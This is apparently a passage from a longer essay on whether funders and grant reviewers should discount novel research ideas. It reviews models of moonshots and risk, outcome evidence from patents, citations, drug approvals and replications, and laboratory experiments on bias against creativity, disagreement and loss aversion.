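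Carnehl and Schneider then let a funder direct one researcher to a moonshot, a question more than 3q beyond the edge of existing knowledge. If she answers one at 6q, her discovery is worth about 1.15q by itself, less than the 1.5q from a discovery at 3q. But the next researcher can now work on the question in the middle, with known answers on both sides. The variance there is 1.5q, half the 3q at the same distance beyond the edge, so the search takes less effort and is more likely to succeed. Success would divide the gap into two stretches of the ideal length, 3q.

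A moonshot is worthwhile in the model only if the funder is patient and research is moderately expensive. If research cost nothing, two researchers could each move 3q and reach the same state of knowledge, with more of the benefit arriving early. Gans stresses this point with a two-period version without research costs, in which an ideal planner never overshoots and then returns to fill the gap. The case for moonshots therefore rests on the costs that hold researchers back. If research is very expensive, the follow-up will probably fail, and the funder does better with a single discovery at 3q. Carnehl and Schneider also warn against "marsshots", which are so far from existing knowledge that nobody can build on them.

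The model supports some penalty on extreme novelty, but it omits the main reason people give for backing extreme ideas, which is the chance that one will prove hugely valuable. In the model, a discovery is valuable only because it improves guesses about related questions, and no single answer can be worth far more than the rest. The model also assumes that researchers do not learn from earlier failures, so after one fails, all the others repeat the attempt and fail too. This assumption raises the value of a moonshot, because a moonshot makes the next researcher less likely to get stuck.

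### Whose risk it is

A project with a higher expected value can still be a bad choice for the person who bears the risk. Suppose a novel project has a 20% chance of being worth 300, for an expected value of 60, and a safe project is worth 50. A scientist who takes the novel project has an 80% chance of ending up with nothing. If a funder supports 100 such projects with independent outcomes, the expected average is 60 per project, with a standard deviation of 12, and the chance of averaging less than 50 is about 19%. With 1,000 projects, that chance is less than 0.5%.

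A funder that supports many projects should be nearly risk neutral, ranking them by expected value and ignoring how much their outcomes might vary. A government has a further reason to do this, since it divides any loss among millions of taxpayers and each one's share is tiny. Gross and Bergstrom, in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, describe the usual assumption in economics that a party who signs many contracts can bear more risk than a worker who signs only one.

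Gross and Bergstrom use this difference to explain why scientists avoid risky projects. The scientific community sees what researchers publish but not how hard they worked or how much risk they took. When a project yields nothing, the researcher may have tried something difficult or may have been idle. Rewards that penalize failure to discourage idleness therefore also discourage risk. A planner who cared mainly about scientific progress could reward major discoveries enough to make the risk worthwhile, but researchers would be worse off because their livelihoods would be so insecure. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that scientists, who largely set their own rewards, will not choose incentives that strong.

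Their model is about researchers, but the same problem plausibly affects whoever chooses the projects. An agency head who sees a failed project cannot easily tell whether the programme officer took a good gamble or read the proposal carelessly. Officers are rarely blamed for wrongly rejecting a proposal. An officer who gets the same credit for every success will prefer a 60% chance of 40 to a 10% chance of 300, even though the second has the higher expected value (30 rather than 24).

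That officer may have accurate beliefs about novel ideas and still hold them to a higher bar to protect themselves. To change this, the funder would have to judge officers on the total value of a large portfolio instead of on each project. Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, contrasts NIH officials' stated wish for high-risk projects with the lower renewal rates of riskier grants. Self-protection by officers would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

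Franzoni and Stephan describe review panels as insuring the funder against research that comes up "empty". Panels look for reasons why a project might yield nothing and pay less attention to what it would be worth if it succeeded. Franzoni and Stephan suggest that panels may fear wasting scarce money, and say this needs investigation. Even on a tight budget, a funder should choose the projects with the highest expected value for their cost rather than those least likely to fail, unless it funds so few that one failure would matter.

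### When caution is right

Small changes to the opening example make the safe idea, worth 50, the better choice. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Worth of pursuing the novel idea |
|---|---|
| None: a test costs 5, and the safe idea is the fallback | 70 |
| The funder must make one irreversible choice, without a test | 30 |
| The test costs 30 | 45 |
| A success is worth no more than 90 | 49 |
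| A failed test does a further 25 of damage | 47.5 |

Damage from failure is probably the least common of these in research. Franzoni and Stephan point out that an unsuccessful project usually leaves knowledge roughly unchanged, and that the money spent is more like the price of a lottery ticket than a loss. Exceptions include harm to patients and serious damage to equipment or reputation. Weitzman's rule can allow for a worse case, where a test might cause an accident that ends the search and wipes out everything gained so far. In the opening example, the funder should not test the novel idea if the chance of such an accident is above about 27%.

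The argument from large numbers is weaker when projects tend to fail together. If the outcomes of the funder's 100 projects have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the SD of their average is about 40 instead of 12, and adding more projects can't bring it below about 38. The same problem affects the ten simultaneous tests. Suppose all ten ideas depend on one theory that has a 20% chance of being true, and each idea has a 50% chance of working if the theory is true and no chance if it is false. Each idea still has a 10% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 65% to 20%.

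A funder that tests such ideas one at a time can benefit from the correlation, because each failure is evidence against the theory. After three failures, the chance that the theory is true has fallen from 20% to about 3%, and the next idea's chance of success is about 1.5%, too low to justify another test at a cost of 5. The funder can then stop, having spent 15 instead of the 50 that ten simultaneous tests would have cost. Weitzman thought it plausible that an idea should be tested earlier if its result reveals something about many others, though he doubted that anyone could turn this into a simple rule.

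## How novel work turns out

To set a calibrated discount, a panel needs to know how often novel ideas succeed, what they are worth on average and how widely their worth varies. Researchers have estimated some of these figures for patents, scientific papers, drugs and psychology findings. They mostly agree that the worth of novel work varies more, but they disagree about whether it is higher or lower on average, partly because they define novelty and success differently.

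### Patents

Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, studied the sources of uncertainty in invention. The patent office usually files a patent under several technical subclasses, and Fleming treated these as the invention's components. He measured novelty by how unfamiliar the components and their combination were, and usefulness by how many later patents cited the invention. New combinations were less useful on average, but their usefulness varied more, which can produce both failures and breakthroughs.

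According to AcaWiki's summary of Fleming's *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, inventions with familiar components were more useful on average but no less variable. Inventions that refined a familiar combination were both more useful and less variable, although a combination lost value as inventors kept using it. A panel that applies the same discount to new combinations of well-understood parts and to ideas with unfamiliar parts will therefore misjudge at least one of them.

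Researchers have often inferred a patent's novelty from its citations, which confuses how new an idea was with how well it did. A researcher interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, described a study that measured novelty from the language of patents instead. It found that most highly cited patents were not truly novel. *Breakthroughs need in-depth knowledge, not just cross-collaboration* (2015), a news item about a study by Kaplan and Vakili, reports that only 1% of the patents in their sample were both novel and economically useful, and that these had the greatest long-term impact on innovation.

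Neither figure is the base rate a panel needs, which is the share of novel patents that succeed. A panel can't work that out from the share of successful patents that are novel. For example, if 5% of all patents and 10% of highly cited patents are novel, most highly cited patents are conventional, but a novel patent is still twice as likely as the average patent to be highly cited.

### Scientific papers

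Uzzi and colleagues (2013) looked for novelty in the reference lists of 17.9 million scientific papers published between 1950 and 2000 (method described in Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, 2015). For each pair of journals in a paper's references, they compared how often papers cited the two together with how often this would happen by chance. They classed a paper as highly novel if at least a tenth of its pairs were rarer than expected by chance, and as highly conventional if its median pair was more common than the median pair in most papers.

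Papers that were both highly novel and highly conventional were the most likely to be highly cited. Among those from the 1990s, 9.11% were in the top 5% of all papers by citations over eight years. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, repeated the analysis with 38 million papers from a different database and found the same pattern, but with a lower rate of 7.85%. In their data, the rate fell from 9.08% for papers from the 1960s to 7.37% for those from the 2000s.

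Novelty in this sense is common. Ke and colleagues' totals for each country imply that about 38% of papers from 1990 to 2019 were highly novel, and that about 8% were also highly conventional. A panel can learn little from such a broad category about a proposal that every reviewer finds strange.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, applied a stricter test to 661,643 research articles published in 2001. They counted an article once for each field it belonged to, which gave over a million observations. An article scored for novelty only if it cited two journals that no article since 1980 had cited together, and it scored higher if the two journals had little in common. About 89% of articles made no new pair. They called an article highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its field, and the median article in this group made seven new pairs.

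They then counted citations over 15 years and compared articles in the same field, controlling for the number of references and authors. Highly novel articles received about 16% more citations on average than articles with no new pairs. Their odds of being in the top 10% of their field, rather than the middle 80%, were 18% higher, and their odds of being in the bottom 10% were 15% higher. Their odds of becoming a "big hit", in the top 1%, were 57% higher. Moderately novel articles, which made at least one new pair but missed the top 1% for novelty, had 3% more citations and 13% higher odds of becoming a big hit. They were no more likely than conventional articles to be in the bottom 10%.

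An increase in odds can sound larger than it is. If 1% of conventional articles become big hits and the odds are 57% higher for highly novel articles, about 1.6% of highly novel articles become big hits.

The measure also relies on information that no reviewer in 2001 could have had. To exclude trivial pairs, Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if later articles reused it within three years. They report that the results hold without this condition. Several results did not hold for the social sciences and humanities, which they attribute to the database's poor coverage of those fields.

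Measuring novelty with different components can reverse the average result. Wang and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Azoulay and others that looked for unusual pairs of medical keywords instead of journals. Papers with more unusual pairs received citations from a broader range of work but fewer citations in total. Boudreau and colleagues also measured novelty with keywords in their grant experiment, so if that kind of novelty does go with fewer citations, some of their reviewers' penalty may have been correct. None of these measures can detect ideas that are new in ways other than combining old components, and Wang and colleagues accept that some breakthroughs are of that kind.

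### Delayed recognition

A panel that reviewed its past decisions after two years would reach a different conclusion from one that waited fifteen. The table shows the odds that a novel article is in the top 1% of its field, relative to a comparable conventional article, based on estimates by Wang and colleagues.

| Years of citations counted | Highly novel articles | Moderately novel articles |
|---|---|---|
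| 1 | 27% lower | 24% lower |
| 2 | 25% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | about equal | 10% lower |
| 4 | 15% higher | 7% lower |
| 7 | 28% higher | about equal |
| 10 | 43% higher | 9% higher |
| 15 | 57% higher | 13% higher |

Wang and colleagues give the example of a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put a slicing machine inside an electron microscope so that it could photograph brain tissue layer by layer. The paper cited 19 journals, and nine of the 171 pairs they form were new. It was in the top 1% for novelty in its field, and researchers have since used the method to try to map the brain's connections. But it did not reach the top 1% for citations in biology until 2012.

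Much of the delay occurs because novel work draws many of its citations from other fields, and these take longer to arrive. Over 15 years, highly novel articles had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited by other fields, but no higher odds of being among the most cited by their own. They were also at a disadvantage within their own field for the first seven years. Grant panelists usually come from the applicant's own field, so their experience of what their colleagues found useful would lead them to underrate this kind of work.

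Novel articles also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, about 17% lower for highly novel articles than for comparable conventional ones. Impact factor is based on citations in the first two years after publication. Publication in lower-impact journals doesn't explain the whole delay, because novel articles in leading journals were also slow to gain citations.

The size of the long-run advantage is less certain than the delay. *A Cautionary Tale in the Quest for Novelty* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016), which summarizes an earlier draft of the study, put the increase in the odds of a big hit at 40% over 14 years. The 2017 version implies 52% over the same period.

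A funder might reasonably value a late success less than an early one. But a panel that learns only from early results will underestimate how often novel work succeeds. It can then fund less novel work and so miss the evidence that would correct its estimate, which is known as the hot stove effect.

### Drugs

Drug development has a clearer definition of success, because a regulator either approves a drug or doesn't. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2022), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured a drug candidate's novelty by comparing its molecule with those of earlier candidates that had reached human trials. For each pair, they divided the number of chemical fragments the two molecules share by the number found in either, which gives a score from 0 (nothing in common) to 1. A candidate is novel if its highest score against any earlier candidate is low. Mevacor, the first approved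 statin (a type of heart drug), had a highest score of 0.25. Zocor, approved four years later, scored 0.82 because it closely resembles Mevacor.

The measure is imperfect. Crestor and Lipitor have different structures, but doctors often prescribe them interchangeably. It also doesn't work for biologics, drugs made from proteins, cells or tissues, which account for about a fifth of drug development.

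In the data, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 18% of drug candidates. Among candidates for the same disease, from the same firm and of similar age, a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered the chance of approval by 4.4 points, or about 24%. The gap persisted among candidates that had reached Phase 1 or Phase 2 trials in people, but Krieger and colleagues found no significant difference among those that had reached Phase 3, the last phase before approval. A base rate for novel drugs is therefore useful when a firm knows little about a candidate, but it should not count against a candidate that has good trial results.

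Novel drugs that win approval are worth more. In an earlier draft, Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2017), in *Developing Novel Drugs*, estimated that an increase in novelty of one standard deviation raised an approved drug's revenue by 15% to 35%. It also made the French health system 33% more likely to classify the drug as highly important. The draft put the fall in the chance of approval at 29%. Multiplying the two effects gives

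0.71 × 1.15 ≈ 0.82 and 0.71 × 1.35 ≈ 0.96

so expected revenue would be between 4% and 18% lower for the more novel drug. On these figures, some penalty would be correct. The calculation ignores the money a firm saves when a drug fails early, and whatever the firm learns from the failure.

The published version estimates expected value more directly. Firms usually patent a molecule before serious development begins, and the change in a firm's share price when it receives the patent reflects what investors think the candidate is worth, allowing for the chance that it fails. Krieger and colleagues studied 701 candidates from 231 listed firms and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty raised the estimated value of the patent by about 10%. As a check, they randomly reassigned the patent dates 5,000 times, and only 2.3% of these trials gave a stronger result in the same direction.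 The patents of novel candidates also received more citations. These results are evidence against penalizing novelty on grounds of expected value, although investors can misjudge novel drugs as easily as reviewers can, and the share-price sample excludes smaller private firms.

A failed drug candidate can also be useful to other firms. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) found that novel candidates were less likely than incremental ones to be approved but more likely to inspire later drugs that succeeded. A firm that cannot charge for what its rivals learn has little reason to count this benefit, but a public funder should.

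If novel candidates are worth more, firms should develop more of them. Krieger and colleagues tested whether a lack of money was holding them back, using Medicare Part D, a 2003 US law that extended prescription drug coverage for the elderly. Suppose two firms each sell one drug with many elderly patients and one with fewer, and each has one patent that will expire soon and one that will last much longer. The firm whose longer patent covers the drug with more elderly patients gains more from the law, even though both have the same average share of elderly patients and the same average patent life. Comparing such firms separates the effect of extra cash from the effect of a bigger market for new drugs.

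The firms that gained more cash developed more new candidates, and the increase was mainly in novel ones. The estimates imply that a 10% rise in research spending increases the number of novel candidates by 10% to 16% and the number of close copies by 0% to 3%. The new candidates included treatments for children and young adults, so the firms were not just pursuing elderly customers. Among listed firms, those with low cash reserves responded strongly and those with ample reserves did not respond.

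Krieger and colleagues conclude that firms had avoided novel drugs because a run of failures might force them to raise money on bad terms. A mistaken belief about how often novel drugs fail would not explain why firms changed their choices when they had more cash, because the extra cash gave them no new information about the drugs. The evidence comes from 270 relatively large, established firms and may not apply to start-ups or public agencies.

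### Surprising findings

Some claims are novel because they contradict what people expected. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repetitions did. The group also rated how surprising each original result was, and the more surprising ones replicated less often, though the correlation was fairly weak (about −0.24). Surprising results may also be more common in the branches of psychology that use smaller samples or noisier measures.

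Some difference of this kind should occur even if all researchers are equally careful. Suppose studies report an effect 80% of the time when it is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. If half of the hypotheses in an area are true, about 94% of its positive findings will be true. If the hypotheses are surprising and only a tenth are true, the share falls to 64%. Equally good replications of the positive findings would succeed about 76% of the time in the first area and 53% in the second. This is shrinkage again, with the prior belief in the hypothesis as the base rate.

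Later work suggests that people can partly detect implausible findings. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave short descriptions of 27 well-known social science findings to people without a psychology doctorate, who predicted which had replicated with 59% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. A discount for surprise therefore has some basis, but a reviewer's sense of surprise is a poor guide to any single finding. A low replication rate also doesn't show that surprising hypotheses are less worth testing, because a surprising claim changes people's beliefs more if it turns out to be true.

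### Average and spread

There is reasonably good evidence that novel drugs and surprising findings have a lower chance of ordinary success. The evidence that novel work has a lower average value is much weaker. Fleming's new combinations and the papers with unusual keywords did worse on average, but the papers with new journal pairs did better, and investors valued novel drug candidates more highly. A reviewer is usually right to mark down a novel project's probability of success, but not necessarily its expected value. For drugs, the best available estimate suggests that the expected value should rise.

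Novel patents and papers both varied more, but for papers the difference is modest. Wang and colleagues used a model in which

variance = mean + dispersion × mean²

and found the dispersion to be 18% higher for highly novel articles. Suppose conventional articles average 20 citations with a dispersion of 1, which gives a standard deviation of 20.5. A highly novel article would then average 23.2 citations with a dispersion of 1.18, and the standard deviation would be 25.7, about a quarter higher. Most of that increase comes from the higher average. If the averages were equal, the higher dispersion alone would raise the standard deviation by only 8%. Novelty of this kind looks much less like a lottery ticket than the earlier example of a 10% chance of 300.

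### Failures that leave no record

The figures for papers cover only projects that produced one. Projects that fail completely often don't, so if novel projects fail this way more often, the published record makes them look better than they are. Highly novel articles get 16% more citations on average, but the advantage per project disappears if novel projects reach publication less than about 86% as often as conventional ones. Their advantage in big hits would disappear only if they reached publication less than about 64% as often. Novel projects could therefore be worse on average and still produce more than their share of exceptional results.

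Selection by editors has a similar effect. If journals hold novel papers to a higher standard, the novel papers they publish will be better than those they receive, and citations to the published papers will overstate the value of a typical novel submission. Patents have the same problem, because inventors rarely patent an idea that did not work.

Drug records are more complete but still have gaps. Krieger and colleagues used a commercial database that may miss compounds that showed no promise in the earliest laboratory tests and left no written record. The 18% approval rate in their data is well above the roughly one in ten they cite for drugs in general, and missing early failures could explain part of the difference. If the missing compounds were more often novel than the recorded ones, the true gap in approval would be wider than 24%.

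From the first human trials onwards, however, the record is nearly complete, because US firms must apply to the FDA before testing a drug in people. Novel candidates that reached this stage were still about 5 percentage points less likely to win approval, so missing records don't explain the gap. Grant funders could build a comparable record, since they know every project they have paid for, including those that never led to a paper. They would have to follow the projects for at least ten years to avoid counting slow successes as failures.

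## Laboratory experiments on risk, loss framing and disagreement

Outcome records show what became of novel work, but not how its judges arrived at their scores. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the idea the same and change only the rater's situation. If people who have just watched a horror film score an idea lower than people who have just watched a wedding, the difference can't come from the idea's merits. But the raters are mostly students or other non-experts, who often have nothing to gain from judging well.

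### Uncertainty and attitudes to creativity

Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) proposed in *The Bias Against Creativity* that people sincerely praise creative ideas but hold a hidden prejudice against them, which surfaces when they want to reduce uncertainty. The paper appeared in *Psychological Science* in 2012.

In their first experiment, they told 28 of the 73 participants that they might receive extra money through a random lottery, and said nothing about extra money to the other 45. A pilot with 82 people had confirmed that the lottery made people feel more uncertain. Everyone then took an Implicit Association Test (IAT), which researchers use to infer attitudes from how fast people sort words. In one round, people press one key for words like "novel" and "original" and for unpleasant words like "vomit" and "poison", and another key for words like "practical" and for pleasant words.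 In another round, the pairings are swapped. Someone who sorts faster when creativity words share a key with unpleasant words presumably associates creativity with unpleasantness.

The score is the difference in speed between the rounds, divided by how much the person's response times vary. A positive score indicates a lean against creativity relative to practicality. The lottery group averaged 0.15 and the other group −0.23. When Mueller and colleagues asked participants directly, the two groups' attitudes to creativity did not differ significantly.

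In the second experiment, 140 undergraduates wrote an essay. Half argued that every problem has only one correct solution, and half that every problem has more than one. They took the same test and then rated the creativity of a running shoe that uses nanotechnology to cool the foot and prevent blisters. The one-solution group rated it 5.06 out of 7 and the other group 5.76, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. A separate group of 36 students who wrote no essay had rated the shoe 5.82, so the one-solution essay probably lowered ratings more than the other essay raised them.

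Lee, Chang and Choi (2017), in *Why Reject Creative Ideas?*, found the same pattern with a different method. They showed each of 192 students in South Korea a frightening film scene, a news report about child abuse or a wedding scene, to induce fear, anger or happiness. Psychologists associate fear with uncertainty, and anger and happiness with certainty. The students then rated the creativity of two ideas: self-driving cars that communicate with each other, and roads that generate electricity when people walk on them. The frightened students rated the ideas about half a standard deviation lower than the others. As before, the groups differed on the IAT but not in the attitudes they reported.

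| Experiment | IAT score under uncertainty | IAT score in comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues, lottery | 0.15 | −0.23 |
| Mueller and colleagues, essay | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Lee and colleagues, film clips | 0.08 (fear) | −0.15 (anger), −0.20 (happiness) |

The differences between groups are reasonably large, but the three scores under uncertainty are close to zero. Given the sample sizes, none of them differs reliably from zero by itself, although together they suggest a slight lean against creativity. "Bias against creativity" is a strong name for this result, since uncertainty mostly removed a preference for creativity over practicality.

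The evidence that a hidden bias lowered the ratings is also weaker than it first looks. In the essay experiment, allowing for IAT scores reduced the effect on the shoe's rating from 0.64 to 0.56 points, so the bias would explain about an eighth of it. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the same adjustment removed about 40% of the effect. Mueller and colleagues also asked people how uncertain they felt about the shoe, and the answers were almost uncorrelated with the creativity ratings (−0.01). If uncertainty about an idea makes people underrate it, those who felt most uncertain should have given the lowest ratings.

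The essay writers could have been rating rationally, since someone who has just argued that every problem has a single correct solution may apply a stricter standard to a new product. The lottery had nothing to do with anybody's ideas, but Mueller and colleagues did not ask the participants in that experiment to rate an idea. The best evidence of a mistake is therefore Lee and colleagues' result, because a horror film has no bearing on how creative a road is. But they had no neutral group, so anger and happiness may have raised ratings instead of fear lowering them. They also did not measure whether the frightened students felt uncertain.

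Lee and colleagues' experiment is a conceptual replication, which tests the same theory with different methods, so it does not show whether the lottery and the essays would have the same effects on a new sample. Neither team asked what an idea was worth or whether anyone should back it, and someone can find a shoe less creative and still want to buy it.

### Underrating originality

Raters can also fail to notice that an idea is novel. In *Idea evaluation*, Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007) asked 181 undergraduates to play a manager at an advertising agency. The students read emails among six teams planning campaigns for a health club or a spring-break travel package, and rated the originality of each team's idea from 1 to 5. The researchers had written the ideas to be low, average or high in originality, with target scores of 1.5, 3 and 4.5. Three psychologists who rated the ideas beforehand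 broadly agreed with the targets.

The students' ratings differed from the target by an average of 1.23 points for the highly original ideas, 0.83 for the average ones and 0.91 for the unoriginal ones. They usually rated the highly original ideas too low.

Shrinkage would produce the same pattern. Suppose a student expects a typical campaign to score 2.5, because highly original campaigns are rare, and moves every rating halfway towards 2.5. An idea that deserves 4.5 then gets 3.5, an error of 1 point, and an idea that deserves 1.5 gets 2, an error of half a point. Licuanan and colleagues suggest that low expectations could cause underrating, and they call this bias, but an unsure rater who knew how rare original campaigns are would also underrate them.

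The target scores are also open to doubt. Licuanan and colleagues print an email exchange from the health club campaign that was meant to be highly original. The team proposes a discount for members who bring a friend, and points towards gift certificates. One team member says a similar offer worked on him at his old club. A student who gave this idea a 3 may therefore have judged it more accurately than the three psychologists did.

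Some students wrote a short report on each team before rating its idea. When the emails were simple, writing about originality reduced the error for highly original ideas from 1.29 to 0.91. When the emails were complicated and the students had no training in what makes teams creative, those who wrote about general performance had an error of 1.70. This suggests that a panel that asks only about performance may overlook what is new in a proposal. But each of the twelve groups had 14 to 16 people, and neither the reports nor the training had a significant effect overall, with benefits appearing only in particular combinations.

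If anything, raters who underrate an idea's originality should penalize it less for being novel, because they can't mark it down for novelty they haven't noticed. Underrating originality does hurt an idea when originality earns marks, as in a competition for innovative designs.

Raters can also discount a novel idea by putting less effort into it. *Not Worth My Time* (2022) describes two studies, with 82 and 162 participants, of how long people spent planning to carry out somebody else's idea. The more novel they thought the idea was, the less its perceived usefulness affected the time they spent. In the second study, this was explained by how far they expected the planning to produce results. Spending less time is sensible if they are right to expect little from planning, but it also makes that belief partly self-fulfilling, since a badly planned idea is more likely to fail.

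### Disagreement as a sign of risk

Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot (2024) studied how much people disagree about an idea's value. They collected 1,088 business pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs seek money from investors (University of Utah, *The fate of novel ideas*). According to Misirlisoy's *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial*, 1,927 people rated how unusual, unique or unfamiliar the pitches were. Another 1,000 people then judged the value of the 250 most novel and 250 least novel pitches, and their judgments varied 7.28% more for the most novel pitches.

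Johnson and Proudfoot found the same pattern in 523 audience evaluations of films at the Sundance Film Festival, where ratings varied more in the categories for experimental work. In another study, hospitality workers estimated how well 40 sandwiches would sell and disagreed more about the unusual ones. However, expert reviewers' scores for grant proposals did not vary more for novel work.

A 7.28% increase in disagreement would by itself justify a discount of less than one point in the earlier shrinkage example. There, a conventional idea that scored 70 had an estimate of 60, and a novel idea with the same score but twice the noise SD had an estimate of 54. If the novel idea's noise SD were only 7.28% higher, its estimate would be 59.3.

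In the last study, 401 investors saw a graph of how experts and colleagues had supposedly rated a product. The average rating was the same for everyone, but the ratings were close together for some investors and spread out for others. Investors were 18% more likely to invest when the ratings were close together, and Misirlisoy reports that they took a wide spread as a sign of risk.

Marking down an idea because reviewers disagree need not be a mistake, because an average is less reliable when the scores behind it vary more. Suppose ten reviewers give an idea an average of 70, and the prior mean is 50 with a prior SD of 10. If individual scores have an SD of 10, the best estimate is about 68. If they have an SD of 20, it is about 64. With a hundred reviewers, the estimates are 69.8 and 69.2, so there is little reason to discount the idea for disagreement. Investors may also dislike risk, which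 is reasonable when their own money is at stake.

Noise should count in favour of a product with a poor average, as it does for a product with a single low score, and an experiment could test whether investors allow for this. Investors who avoided disagreement about both poorly and highly rated products would either dislike risk or believe that disagreement itself predicts failure.

That belief could be correct, but Johnson and Proudfoot's studies, as the university and Misirlisoy describe them, recorded opinions of the ideas and did not follow what happened to them. The sandwich study also suggests caution, because the workers disagreed more about the conventional sandwiches when asked how well each would do at a restaurant that specialises in sandwiches nobody has tried before. The sandwiches were the same in both versions of the study, so the disagreement came partly from how well a sandwich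 fitted the question.

Johnson similarly argues in Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas* (2024) that disagreement about an idea may reveal more about the evaluators, who use different criteria, than about the idea. As an army officer in Afghanistan, he proposed that soldiers leave their armoured vehicles and look for buried bombs on foot. Some colleagues thought this brilliant, and others thought he wouldn't survive two weeks. He believes the critics were judging by their experience in Iraq, where insurgents hid different kinds of bombs and the tactic would have been terrible.

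Johnson recommends that evaluators agree on criteria and give more weight to judges with relevant experience. A panel that did this would remove the disagreement caused by judges using different criteria, and the remaining disagreement would better indicate how uncertain the idea was.

### Avoiding risk when it pays

Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2020), in *The Risk of Caution*, tested whether people would choose risky research projects if they had good reason to. The 191 participants, business and finance master's students at the University of California, San Diego, typically had five years of work experience. They acted as the head of a company's research division and chose among projects that seven reviewers had each scored from 1 to 5. They saw only these scores and their average, with no information about how novel the projects were.

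After each choice, the researchers drew the project's result at random from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of its reviewer scores. More disagreement among reviewers therefore meant a wider range of possible results, good and bad, and the instructions explained this. The top quarter of participants in each session won $25 and the top tenth $100. Everyone received $15 for taking part, so nobody could lose money by taking risks.

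In such a contest, a participant whose expected total is below the winning score should prefer the riskier of two projects with the same average. This is true no matter how much the participant dislikes risk, because a low total and a middling total both win nothing.

Most students did the opposite. When two projects had the same average, they chose the one with less disagreement 75% of the time. In the first experiment, raising the variance of a project's scores from 0.45 to 1.79 lowered the chance that a student chose it from 36% to 31%. In the second experiment, Carson and colleagues displayed the variance on the screen. This should have made the better choice easier to see, but the drop grew from 5 percentage points to 9.

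Carson and colleagues illustrate the effect with two projects that both average 4. One gets a 4 from every reviewer, and the other gets three 3s, one 4 and three 5s. They estimate that students would be 16 percentage points less likely to choose the second project. Under the experiment's rules, the second project's result would exceed 5 about 16% of the time, while the first's would always be 4.

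Students might have brought in a sensible habit from outside the experiment and shrunk an average more toward the overall mean when reviewers disagreed. If project averages have a mean of 3.5 and an SD of about 0.74, which roughly fits the spread that Carson and colleagues report, an average of 4 would shrink to 3.95 for a low-variance project and 3.84 for a high-variance one. That difference could decide a choice between two projects with the same average, but it cannot explain why students in the second experiment were more likely to choose a low-variance project with a middling average than a high-variance project with a high average.

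Confusion explains little of the result either. About a third of the students left part of their budget unspent in a later task, which Carson and colleagues treat as a sign of inattention, but the students who spent everything also avoided variance. Students who had worked in research and development avoided it less, as did those who liked risk in a separate test. Students who had taken more finance courses avoided it more. Such courses usually teach students to avoid variance when expected returns are equal, so some may have applied a rule that works for savings but fails in a contest. The quarter of students whose choices had the most variance were three times as likely to win a prize as the quarter whose choices had the least.

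These students had correct information about the spread of results and still demanded more from risky projects. In the terms used in research on discrimination, this looks more like taste than false belief, although some students may have misunderstood what the contest rewarded.

If novel ideas attract more disagreement and people avoid disagreement, novel ideas would face a penalty, but the 7.28% increase in the spread of opinions that Johnson and Proudfoot measured would produce only a small one. An average project in Carson and colleagues' experiments had a variance of 0.95. An increase of that size raises the variance to about 1.09 at most, and the chance that a student chooses the project falls by less than one percentage point, even at the steeper rate of the second experiment. This rough calculation combines different people, scales and tasks, and stranger ideas than *Shark Tank* pitches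 might divide opinion much more.

### Losses and one-at-a-time decisions

Whether people avoid an uncertain option can also depend on what they compare it with. In *Prospect Theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that a loss weighs more heavily than an equal gain, a pattern called loss aversion. A common estimate is that losses weigh about twice as much.

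Consider again the novel project with a 20% chance of being worth 300 and the safe project worth 50. A funder who starts from nothing sees two possible gains, and the novel project has the higher expected value, 60 against 50. A funder who is already counting on the 50 sees the novel project as a 20% chance of gaining 250 and an 80% chance of losing 50. If losses count double, it is worth

0.2 × 250 − 2 × 0.8 × 50 = −30

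and the funder rejects it. The project and the probabilities are the same in both cases. Novel ideas are particularly exposed to this effect because the conventional option is often what will happen if nobody does anything, which makes it the natural reference point. The calculation leaves out other parts of the theory, including people's tendency to give small probabilities too much weight, which would favour long shots.

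Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, added that managers tend to consider each decision by itself, as if they would never face another like it. This narrow framing makes loss aversion more harmful. The table shows how the same loss-averse funder would value several independent copies of the novel project if it judged them together.

| Projects judged together | Expected gain over choosing the safe project each time | Worth to the loss-averse funder |
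|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −30 |
| 5 | 50 | −32 |
| 11 | 110 | 4 |
| 20 | 200 | 73 |

A funder who evaluates eleven projects one at a time rejects them all, while a funder with the same attitude to losses who evaluates them together accepts them, because the successes offset the failures and the funder feels only the net result.

Kahneman and Lovallo also described an opposite error. People who forecast a project's results from its own details, and ignore how similar projects have turned out, are usually too optimistic. Timid choices and optimistic forecasts can partly offset each other, so a panel that became less timid without correcting its forecasts could fund too many weak ideas.

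Loss aversion and narrow framing are mistakes for a funder that can absorb failures, but not necessarily for a researcher whose job depends on one project.

Carson and colleagues' third experiment comes closest to testing the effect of a portfolio. Students had budgets of $12 million to $19 million and chose sets of projects from a list of ten that cost between $1 million and $10 million each. They were still cautious when choosing a whole set. When two portfolios had equal averages, 75% of students again took the one with less variance. They were about twice as reluctant to take on variance with small budgets as with large ones. Carson and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could be partly mechanical, since a student with more money may run out of low-variance projects.

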